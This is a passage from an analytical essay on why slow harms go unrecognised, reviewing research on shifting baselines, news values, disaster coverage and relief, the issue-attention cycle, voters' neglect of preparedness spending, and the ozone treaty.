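Researchers have found shifting baselines in many places, but much of their evidence is weak. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. Of the 77 measures in these studies, older people had the higher baseline in 55 (71 percent, or 86 percent of the clear results) and younger people in nine, while 13 were unclear or conflicting. The pattern was most consistent for natural resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and less so for climate change (24 of 42).

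These figures come from vote counting, in which each measure gets one vote for the direction of the difference, regardless of its size or statistical significance. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought their water had become worse or scarcer was more than 70 percent lower in the younger generations than in the older ones. Other studies found almost no difference. The studies averaged 2.0 on a five-point quality scale, and only about half considered explanations other than age, such as gender. Soga and Gaston also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no effect of age may not have published.

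Another problem is that only some of the studies tested the idea directly, by asking people what they considered normal. In others, people were asked how much things had changed, and older people can be expected to report more change because they have lived through more of it. In the 2 percent example, someone who has fished for 50 years would correctly report a loss of 64 percent, and someone who has fished for five would correctly report 10 percent. The gap is evidence of amnesia only if the younger fisher also thinks the stock was no larger before they started fishing, as the beginners in Arraial do Cabo did when they believed that the shark had always been rare. Researchers can also ask everyone about the same period, as in interviews in the northern Gulf of California, where older fishers tended to report a greater decline since 1970 than younger fishers did.

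A British survey, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked members of the public, in online questionnaires, how the numbers of ten bird species had changed. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the baseline appeared to shift with each generation. A few participants seemed to have personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but didn't remember any change.

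The survey also suggests that the amnesia weakens support for conservation. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, two of the three most threatened species on the list, older participants were more likely to know how the birds were declining and more likely to support protecting them. But older people might support conservation for other reasons.

The evidence from conservation management is less worrying. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that participants' experience had no significant effect on their views of the current, maximum or target numbers of any species. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but the researchers calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. One possible reason is that wildlife managers can look up counts instead of relying on memory.

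*Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides another test. It compares written records of wet and dry years in China's Yellow River Basin with tree rings, which reflect rainfall but not people's expectations. Each year between 1470 and 1900 was sorted into one of five levels, from severe drought to severe wetness. The written records and tree rings gave the same level in only 39 percent of the 208 years covered by both.

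Some of the mismatches might arise because the chroniclers judged each drought against the years they had lived through. If so, the chronicles and tree rings should agree better when the dryness of each tree-ring year is compared with that of the years around it. Agreement did improve, most of all with windows of 20 to 40 years, or about one generation.

The improvement was small, however. Over the whole period, the correlation rose by at most 5 percent, from 0.19 to about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers looked at two centuries at a time, the best window averaged 33 years and the gain reached about 20 percent. The tree rings also agree only modestly with modern rainfall measurements, so some of the chroniclers' apparent mistakes may be errors in the tree-ring record. The result fits generational amnesia, but this study alone is weak evidence for it.

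### Declines that never happened

People seem too slow to recognize decline, but they also report declines that probably never happened. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 questions from surveys that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less honest, kind or ethical. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The rate was about the same in every decade. In surveys from 59 other countries, the figure was 86 percent.

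To find out whether morality had declined, the two psychologists used surveys that asked only about the present, such as whether someone had treated the respondent with respect the day before. They found 107 such questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. If people had been getting worse for decades, the answers should have become more negative, but they hardly changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in answers.

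Shifting baselines give a reason to doubt this. If people had become ruder, respondents might still say that others treated them with respect, because their idea of respect had slipped. Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipate this objection, noting that drivers in 1942 and 2022 might both call Los Angeles traffic "heavy". But most of their questions were about specific acts, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a line or had been mugged. It's hard to see how the meaning of "stranger" or "line" could have changed enough to hide a decline.

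There is also a little behavioral evidence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray them, cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, though most people believe it fell.

The psychologists suggest that two biases together could produce the illusion. People pay more attention to bad behavior than to good, and the media show them plenty of it, so the present looks grim. Bad memories fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken or reverse when people think about those they know personally, because most of their information about them is positive. Participants did say that the individual friends, relatives and colleagues they had known for 15 years had improved. People should also see no decline in the years before they were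 born, which they can't remember. On average, participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. The psychologists say these results make their explanation plausible but don't prove it.

Older participants reported a larger total decline than younger ones, but only because they were thinking about a longer period. Both groups reported the same decline per year. Many studies treat greater reported decline among older people as a sign of shifting baseline syndrome, but the same pattern can appear when nothing has declined.

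An age gap in perceptions is therefore not enough to show shifting baseline syndrome. Papworth and colleagues proposed two conditions: the environment must actually have changed, and people's perceptions must be consistent with the data on that change. The Florida reefs meet the first condition, because the photographs show that the large fish disappeared. Everyday morality apparently doesn't meet it, so older people's belief that the world was kinder in their youth isn't knowledge that the young have lost.

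The source of people's impressions also matters. The fishers were recalling fish they had caught or failed to catch themselves, but nobody has firsthand experience of people in general, and much of what anyone believes about them comes from the news.

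## Why does the news pass over slow harm?

Editors can report only a tiny fraction of what happens in a day. The features that make them likely to report something are called news values, and slow harm lacks several important ones. For example, a rising cancer rate doesn't come with a date and a death toll the way an earthquake does, so someone has to look for them.

### Twelve factors

The best-known list of news values comes from Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), published four years before Galtung's paper on structural violence. They compare an editor to someone turning a radio dial. Every station broadcasts all the time, because something is always happening to everyone, and the listener stops only at certain kinds of signal. From this comparison they derive eight factors that should apply in any culture. They add four that seem important at least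 in the "northwestern corner of the world", such as whether an event involves famous people or powerful countries.

Slow harm does especially poorly on four of the twelve. One example is the chemical plant described earlier, which causes about 20 extra cancers among 10,000 neighbors over twenty years.

Galtung and Ruge's first factor is frequency, the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning. Editors prefer events that fit their publication's schedule. A murder happens between one issue of a daily newspaper and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story in the morning. A dam takes years to build, and the work goes unnoticed until the dam is inaugurated. The plant adds about one cancer a year, so on almost any day a newspaper would have nothing new to report unless someone published a study or filed a lawsuit.

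An event also has to be large enough to make the news, and a sudden increase counts as well as the absolute level. Twenty cancer cases in a week would be a front-page story, but one extra case a year is smaller than the usual chance variation in the number of cases.

The third factor is unambiguity, which means that editors prefer an event with one clear interpretation. The plant's cancers are ambiguous because the company could truthfully say that no doctor has traced any patient's illness to its chemicals.

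Finally, news stories tend to be about people. Galtung and Ruge think reporters like to present an event as a sentence in which a named person does something, which is similar to how Galtung later described personal violence. They suggest this is partly because a person can act within a day, while a social structure is hard to locate in time. A story about a person also takes less work, since one interview and a photograph are enough, while a story about a structure requires many interviews and a lot of data.

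Slow harm does satisfy one of the other factors, because it is bad news. But Galtung and Ruge think bad news gets reported partly because it tends to happen quickly. Raising a person takes about two decades, while an accident can kill one in a moment. They also suspect that where decline is normal, improvement is more newsworthy. When an important person is ill, for example, reporters make more of the slightest recovery than of a steady deterioration. Similarly, if a fishery shrinks by 2 percent a year, an occasional good season might get more coverage than the decline.

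An event doesn't have to satisfy all twelve factors, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Galtung and Ruge imagine an editor who requires six. An event can satisfy exactly six of the twelve in 924 ways. If a harm always fails the four factors above, it has eight left and can satisfy exactly six of them in 28 ways. If it also happens to ordinary people in a poor country whose culture is unfamiliar to the reader, it fails three more. That leaves five, which is too few to get into the newspaper.

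Real editors don't add up points like this, and some factors surely matter more than others. But the example suggests why Nixon's cases are so easy to overlook. They are slow, and they tend to happen to people whom editors in rich countries would be less likely to write about anyway. Galtung and Ruge similarly predict that the more distant a country is, the more the news about it will consist of sudden events. Readers hear about a coup but not the years of small changes that led to it, so events there seem to happen without warning.

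The evidence in the original paper is thin. Galtung and Ruge tested some of their predictions on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Since all three were crises, the cuttings can't show how the newspapers treated slow change. Galtung and Ruge say they hypothesize the factors rather than demonstrate them.

### Truckers and spaniels

In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001), who had both worked as journalists, looked for the twelve factors in ordinary news. They read 1,276 stories, each the most prominent on its page, from the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph over one month in 1999, and noted which factors seemed to be present.

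Unambiguity was the most common factor, appearing in 46 percent of the stories. Frequency appeared in 37 percent, reference to persons in 33 percent, and threshold, the size of an event, in only 14 percent. Harcup and O'Neill were surprised that size counted for so little. They often wondered why a story was in the newspaper, and one of the Daily Mail's lead stories was about a spaniel that had survived a 250-foot fall.

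They proposed a new list of ten news values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda. They dropped frequency because many stories had no clear timescale, and unambiguity because journalists learn to write an unambiguous opening even when the subject is unclear, as they did with NATO's bombing of Serbia.

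Harcup and O'Neill dropped frequency, but their study can't show that editors gave slow harm a fair chance. They looked only at published stories and, as they acknowledge, content analysis can't reveal which stories editors rejected or never noticed. Their reasons for dropping frequency also leave much of the problem in place. They say that public relations staff can create events to suit the press, and that journalists are good at picking out a small event from a longer one. Both get around the mismatch in timing, but someone still has to supply or find the small event. The owner of a chemical plant may well have a press office to create such events, while its neighbors probably don't.

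The last item on the new list is more promising. In the month of the study, the Sun was running a "Save our truckers" campaign, with its own logo and a stream of stories about rising road tax and diesel prices. A gradual rise in costs isn't obviously more exciting than a gradual rise in cancers, but editors can keep a gradual harm in the news if they decide to.

In a second revision, also called *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) asked how much news values had changed since the earlier studies. Turner notes that they added "shareability" to account for online and social media. The list now has 15 values, according to the textbook page *News Values*, including exclusivity. A slow harm could score well on exclusivity, since a reporter who investigates one may have no competitors.

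### Relief and the Olympics

News values would matter less if governments helped people regardless of what was on television. This is hard to test, because a terrible disaster would attract both reporters and aid even if officials never watched the news. Officials may also alert the press to a disaster they already plan to help with. We therefore can't learn how coverage affects aid simply by comparing disasters that were covered with disasters that weren't.

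Eisensee and Strömberg get around this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, which begins with two storms in India. One, in May 1999, reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. The other storm, of similar size, had struck about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

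Two storms are weak evidence, so the economists studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of evening news broadcasts on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN for stories that mentioned the country and the type of disaster. The networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, part of the US government's aid agency, sent relief to 19 percent.

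Next, they needed something that changes the chance of coverage but is unrelated to how much help people need. Economists call this an instrument. The first was the Olympic Games, because an earthquake in Peru is just as severe during the opening ceremony but has to compete with the Games for time in a half-hour broadcast. The second was the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their first three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. These segments are short on quiet days, but on October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, they took up 16 and a half minutes.

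Disaster victims were less likely to get relief when there was more competing news, which suggests that coverage affects relief. When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. The economists estimate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

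For every four disasters that lost coverage to longer top stories, about three lost relief. If the other news affected relief only by displacing coverage, then losing coverage lowered a disaster's chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The preferred estimate, which uses both instruments and accounts for the numbers killed and affected, is 68 points. Its standard error is 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just under 20 points to nearly 100.

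This large effect applies only to marginal disasters, which the networks cover when little else is happening and skip when they are busy. Other disasters are so severe that relief is certain, as it was after the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, or so small that relief is very unlikely even with coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points for the average disaster. Even that is probably too high, because networks tend to cover disasters that are worse in ways the casualty figures don't capture.

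The Simpson trial and the Olympics may distract officials as well as reporters, so relief could fall in busy periods even if news coverage had no effect on it. The economists dropped the four Summer Games that had caused political trouble, and the Olympic effect on relief was just as strong. They also excluded the busiest third of each year, reasoning that officials don't send more aid just because there is little other news. The estimates were similar, though much less precise. These checks make the distraction explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

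The study doesn't show how coverage produces relief. Viewers may lobby their representatives, or officials may want the good publicity or take a news story as a sign that the public cares.

### Is one death in a volcano worth 40,000 in a famine?

The Olympics can delay or bury news of any disaster, fast or slow. Eisensee and Strömberg compared types of disaster to find out whether networks treat slow ones differently. The last column of the table shows how many deaths in each type of disaster would produce the same chance of coverage as one death in a volcanic eruption, all else being equal.

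| Type of disaster | Number | Covered by the networks | Received US relief | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Fire | 129 | 14% | 13% | 12 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Landslide | 310 | 7% | 6% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
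| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 1% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

People often quote the last figure, sometimes for the wrong type of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg write in their introduction that 40,000 people must die in a drought for every person killed by a volcano, but their results give that ratio for food shortages and a ratio of about 2,400 for droughts. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017) correctly gives the larger number for food shortages.

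Even the correct figure is uncertain. The data included only 38 food shortages, and 3 percent of 38 is one, so the networks apparently covered a single food shortage in 34 years. The calculation also turns modest differences in coverage into very large ratios. In the underlying model, ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. After adjusting for deaths and other differences, the gap between volcanoes and food shortages is 64 points. Closing that gap therefore takes 64/14, or about 4.6, tenfold increases in deaths, and 10^4.6 is about 40,000. The standard error of the food shortage estimate is 10 points, enough to multiply or divide the ratio by five.

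The economists' method of counting coverage also puts slow disasters at a disadvantage. They counted a story only if it aired between two days before the disaster's recorded date and 40 days after it. That works for an earthquake, but reporters may not reach a famine until months after it begins. They also had to leave out 408 disasters because the database gave only the year, and I expect slow ones to be overrepresented among them.

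Speed can't fully explain the ranking. Droughts, epidemics and food shortages are near the bottom, as the theory of news factors predicts, but so are cold waves, which pass fairly quickly. Landslides are over in minutes, yet they rank far below volcanoes. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, pointed to what the camera can show, writing that famines offer "fewer spectacular events" than earthquakes or eruptions.

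Droughts got little coverage, yet they received relief more often than any other type of disaster in the table. The United States sent relief to about 98 of the 326 droughts, or 30 percent, while the networks covered about 13. Even if every drought on television received relief, more than 80 others received it without appearing on the evening news in the period the economists searched, so officials evidently had other ways of finding out about them.

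Droughts were also the deadliest disasters in the data and affected the most people, so they may have needed relief more often than they got it. The study records only whether the aid office responded, not whether it sent enough. For most of the period, a disaster declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000, and any further help was decided later. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that television shifts relief toward victims of volcanoes and earthquakes and away from victims of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Their two sets of results make that a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure the effect of coverage separately for droughts.

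Another of their findings may matter more for slow harm. When a disaster killed ten times as many people, its chances of getting coverage and of getting relief each rose by about ten percentage points. When it left ten times as many people injured, homeless or otherwise in need, its chance of relief rose by about the same amount, but its chance of coverage rose by only three points. Reporters responded mainly to deaths. A slow harm can make people ill or drive them off their land for years before it kills many of them, and during those years it has little of what draws news coverage.

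The study leaves out the slowest harms. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the media prompt governments to relieve famines at the expense of everyday hunger, because famines are more dramatic. A famine develops more slowly than an earthquake but faster than chronic malnutrition. A disaster database will include famines but not chronic malnutrition, so the study probably understates how much coverage depends on speed.

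Location also mattered. For disasters of the same type and severity, it took about 45 deaths in Africa to match the coverage of one death in Europe, and 91 in the Pacific, where the Marshall Islands are.

### Has online news changed the pattern?

Online outlets still seem to prefer some disasters to others, even though a website has no half-hour limit and can cover a drought without dropping another story. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) measured how many more articles foreign outlets published about a country in the three days after a disaster struck it. The study covered 3,769 disasters and used 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries.

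Coverage rose by 7.4 percent after an earthquake, 2.9 percent after a technological disaster such as a transport accident, 2.1 percent after a wildfire and 1.3 percent after a storm. Fetzer and Garg found no reliable increase for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The pattern was similar across the outlets' home countries.

For droughts, this result is partly a product of the method. A drought's start is hard to date, and nobody would expect a surge of articles in its first three days. Fetzer and Garg also tried a window of a week on either side of the start date, but that does little to solve the problem. Floods are more informative, because they often arrive suddenly and still produced no clear increase in coverage. Fetzer and Garg think editors favor disasters that make dramatic pictures, though floods can also make dramatic pictures.

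Deaths mattered here too. Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, which looks very much like the threshold Galtung and Ruge described.

How much attention a death toll attracts depends on where the people died and where the news outlet is based. In Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention from German outlets as one that kills 43 in Italy. For Indian outlets, 45 deaths in Bangladesh attract as much as 100 in Italy. These are predictions for imaginary storms, and the model explains only about 19 percent of the variation in coverage, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Social ties between countries strengthened the effect of deaths on coverage more than trade or a shared colonial past did.

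Online publishing could make the mismatch in timing worse. Galtung and Ruge remarked that if newspapers came out every minute, they might report the death of a single soldier instead of the battle. News sites now update by the minute, so by the same reasoning they should follow a battle better than a daily newspaper does, without being any more likely to notice a change that takes twenty years.

Data journalism, in which reporters analyze large sets of records, could help the news cover slow harm. A reporter could compare cancer rates around the plant with rates elsewhere and publish the result as today's news, because the discovery would be a new event even though the cancers had built up over decades. Fetzer and Garg's article counts don't separate this kind of reporting from the rest, so they can't show whether it has made slow harm more visible.

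It is also unclear who would read better coverage of slow harm. Galtung and Ruge wanted journalists to learn to report long-term developments, with more background and less emphasis on single events. They thought the elite newspapers were already trying to do much of this, but that mostly elite readers bought them. Better reporting, they feared, could therefore widen the gap between what those readers and everyone else knew about the world.

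## Why do governments act late on slow harm?

Public concern about a slow harm often comes late and doesn't last. Politicians who act anyway may get little credit, because voters can't see a prevented disaster the way they can see help arriving after a real one.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm about domestic problems depends less on how bad they are than on a regular cycle of growing interest followed by boredom. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

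In the first stage, the harm exists and some experts are worried, but most people haven't noticed. In the second, a dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, alarms the public. People are also optimistic, because politicians assure them that the country can soon solve the problem. In the third stage, they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid a subject that makes them feel threatened, and the rest get bored. Another issue has usually reached its second stage by then. In the fifth stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although Downs noted that agencies and programs created during the period of alarm almost always survive.

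Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, and gave poverty and malnutrition as examples. This is less true of harms that accumulate. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit before the public notices climate change is still in the atmosphere after public interest fades, so climate change can keep getting worse.

According to Downs, problems that go through the cycle have three characteristics to some degree. Only a minority suffers much, usually less than 15 percent of the population. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting, or has stopped being exciting. The 20 extra cancers that the chemical plant causes among its 10,000 neighbors have all three. Almost everyone nearby stays healthy, the plant provides jobs, and there is nothing to show on television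 every night. If a news report alarmed the town, Downs would expect the alarm to fade.

### Did concern about the environment fade?

Downs was writing two years after the first Earth Day, the mass demonstration of April 1970. He expected interest in the environment to decline as interest in other issues does, but more slowly, because smog is visible and affects nearly everyone in a city. Politicians could also blame it on a few large companies, and technology might remove some of the pollution without people having to live differently. The conservative blog Power Line credits Downs with foreseeing the environmental movement's "slow and agonizing death spiral", though it acknowledges that he expected this cycle to be longer than most.

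He was roughly right about the timing. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that the excitement after Earth Day lasted almost a decade, and that she had watched the media go through the full cycle twice on the environment. During the first cycle, the United States set up the Environmental Protection Agency and passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972, all of which have outlasted the excitement. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea on the history of American government organizations and found that activity in a policy area usually peaks at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. A short period of alarm can therefore have lasting effects if it produces a law or an agency.

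"Death spiral" is a poor description of public opinion, however. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, observed in the 1990s that few Americans had supported a substantial commitment to the environment around 1970, while large majorities in all social groups now did. The National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) distinguishes the salience of an issue, meaning how much immediate personal interest people have in it, from the strength of their concern. Downs's cycle mainly describes salience, and people can care about clean water for decades without thinking about it very often.

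Coverage of climate change shows the same difference. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder tracks 131 newspapers, radio stations and television outlets in 59 countries, according to CU Boulder Today (2026). MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) reports that coverage in 2025 was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent below its 2021 peak. It fell further in 2026. MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) reports that newspaper coverage in March was 38 percent lower than a year earlier. The gap had shrunk to 2 percent by August, but coverage over the first eight months of the year was still 25 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026).

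Part of the gap closed because early 2025 had been unusually busy, with wildfires in Los Angeles and a new US president who opposed climate policy. But coverage itself also rose during Europe's summer heat waves, by 14 percent in June alone. The extreme weather brought the subject back into the news, but coverage stayed below its earlier level.

Climate coverage has peaked several times, in 2007, 2009, 2019 and 2021, rather than rising and falling once. Even after the recent decline, 2025 had more coverage than any year from 2010 to 2018. This fits Downs's claim that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. Yale's polling has consistently found that about two-thirds of Americans say they are worried about the climate, according to a Guardian article quoted in MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026).

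The counts probably exaggerate the decline a little. MeCCO searches for "climate change" and "global warming", so, as a researcher points out in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, it can miss articles about Britain's dispute over "net zero" that use neither phrase. Competition from other news, rather than boredom, may also be the main cause of the decline. US broadcast networks cut their climate coverage by 35 percent in 2025, and Grist quotes a media monitor who blames the stream of news that the Trump administration deliberately produced. If she is right, a government can shorten the public's attention to a slow problem by giving reporters something more urgent to cover, which Downs's model leaves out.

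### Why voters reward relief but not prevention

A politician could still prevent a slow harm while the public was thinking about something else. To test whether voters reward such foresight, Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

They divided the spending into relief, mostly direct payments after a disaster, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They then asked whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either in the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so permanent differences between places such as Miami and rural Kansas can't explain their results.

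Relief spending won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no effect on average. When the researchers left out one election at a time, the estimate for preparedness was usually slightly negative but never clearly different from zero.

The budget was about what we would expect if presidents had noticed this. The table shows federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It excludes a firefighting program that grew rapidly after the September 11, 2001, attacks and mostly concerned terrorism.

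| Election | Relief | Preparedness | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

This seems unreasonable because preparedness apparently works very well. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 percent more preparedness spending in a county reduces later disaster damage by a little over 0.1 percent. Since disasters cost about $16.5 billion a year and the government spent only $195 million a year preparing for them, an extra 1 percent would cost about $2 million a year and prevent roughly $17 million of damage. Healy and Malhotra themselves calculate that each dollar spent saves more than $7 within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

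The usual margin of error around the $15 estimate runs from about $4 to $26, if savings are proportional to the estimated effect on damage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advertises a saving of $6 per dollar, based on a separate study of 23 years of federal grants. All of these figures are well above the $1 the government spends.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters might ignore such a good investment. A relief check goes to one household, while a levee protects everyone, including people who didn't vote for it. Reporters film rescues but seldom drainage work. The levee may be useful only after the president who paid for it has left office, and even then nobody can see the flood that would have happened without it. Voters may also care more about the present. The researchers didn't test these explanations against each other.

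A later study, described by WashU (2021), found that people oppose preparedness spending mainly because they don't know about its benefits or misunderstand them. Lack of experience with disasters didn't seem to be the reason. This is fairly encouraging, because information is easier to provide than experience.

These studies cover sudden disasters, so they don't directly measure how voters respond to slow harm. Governments probably have less incentive to prevent slow harm than sudden disasters. People may see a levee hold during a memorable storm, but no single event shows them that a limit on a carcinogen worked. If it does work, the cancer rate twenty years later is slightly lower than it would have been, a difference that only epidemiologists are likely to notice.

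### Why a town might not want a floodwall

Local governments may also act late to avoid alerting home buyers to danger. A floodwall protects houses but also shows buyers that the area floods, and Magontier (2020) argues in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?* that some local governments put off protective work for this reason.

He imagines two towns that face the same danger. One has raised its buildings and strengthened them against wind, and the other has done nothing. A buyer who knows little about storms may think the unprotected town is safer, since nobody there seems worried. A well-informed buyer will suspect that the protected town is safer and choose it. So as long as most buyers are uninformed, a council that wants to keep property prices up may do better by doing nothing about the danger. Once newspapers have reported the danger, staying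 silent no longer helps, and a floodwall reassures buyers.

This is hard to test by comparing places with more and less storm coverage, because a community that worries about storms may both read more about them and prepare more for them. Magontier instead used the overlap between each storm and a newspaper's circulation area. A paper is likely to write about a storm that hits most of its readers but may write little about one that hits only a few, even though those few had the same weather. He compared ZIP codes in the same county and year, assuming that the exact edge of a storm is unrelated to the newspaper market. He also checked that the overlap predicted how many storm articles the papers published.

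He measured preparation by the number of projects that local governments submitted to a FEMA grant program. The program pays at least 75 percent of the cost, and communities don't compete for the money, so a lack of funds is a less likely reason for not applying.

In places hit by a storm, a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised the average number of projects by 54 percent. Where coverage was low, local governments didn't start such projects after a storm. The same increase in coverage reduced housing sales by almost 2 percent and new building permits by about 1 percent, as one would expect if buyers were learning bad news.

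Coverage can therefore influence prevention, just as television news can influence disaster relief. It is less certain that local governments were hiding the risk. Coverage might also have led residents to demand protection, or reminded officials that grants were available. Magontier's best evidence for concealment is that coverage mainly affected visible construction. It had less effect on measures such as buying up land, which are less likely to alert outsiders. The effect was also concentrated in places with many rented, vacant or mortgaged homes, where outside investors are probably more important. The study is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

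The same reasoning could apply to slow harm. If a town tests its wells for an industrial solvent, it may find some, and the result could lower the price of every house. Without a test, residents may drink contaminated water for years, but the council has nothing to disclose.

### Waiting for a disaster

The riots Downs mentioned are an example of a focusing event, a sudden and striking event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defines the term more strictly. The event must be fairly rare, cause harm or reveal a danger of greater harm, and affect a particular place or community. The public and officials must also learn of it at almost the same time.

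The last requirement matters because an industry can often keep a problem off the political agenda while only specialists know about it. When everyone sees an oil spill on the same evening, the industry loses that advantage, and groups that had been losing the argument can point to the spill. Birkland studied how discussion in congressional hearings changed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

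A disaster alone isn't enough to produce a law, though. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because the scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes were organized and had proposals ready. There was no comparable group for hurricanes. Advocates also have to act quickly. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who says that journalists move on to newer stories unless new events keep bringing them back.

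Slow harm poorly fits almost every part of Birkland's definition. It isn't sudden, it may be too dispersed to belong to one place, and officials or companies may know about it for years before the public does. Campaigners therefore often have to wait, while the harm continues, for an event that can represent the whole problem, such as a spill from a factory that has been leaking for decades.

An event that prompts governments to act may also draw their attention to the wrong part of the problem. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics of the government's response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 focused on its failure to help victims afterwards. The officials said this was partly why relief grew at the expense of preparedness. After September 11, spending on preparedness for terrorism rose, while spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell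 by two-thirds. Similarly, a factory spill might lead to stricter rules about accidents but not about daily leaks.

### The ozone layer

Governments did act fairly early against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would cause more skin cancers, many of them decades later.

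The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, even though nobody could name a victim. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs before the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

Governments did have a focusing event before they approved the ozone treaty. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and satellite images of the "ozone hole" soon made a theoretical danger visible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole didn't drive the negotiations, because scientists hadn't yet established what caused it. The images probably still influenced the politicians who had to approve the treaty. But the spray can ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole, so at least some governments acted on a prediction.

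Ozone loss also lacked the characteristics that Downs associated with fading interest. It threatened nearly everyone instead of a small minority. People benefited from CFCs, but they could switch to a different deodorant without much sacrifice. The problem was fairly dramatic too, because a hole in the ozone layer can cause cancer.

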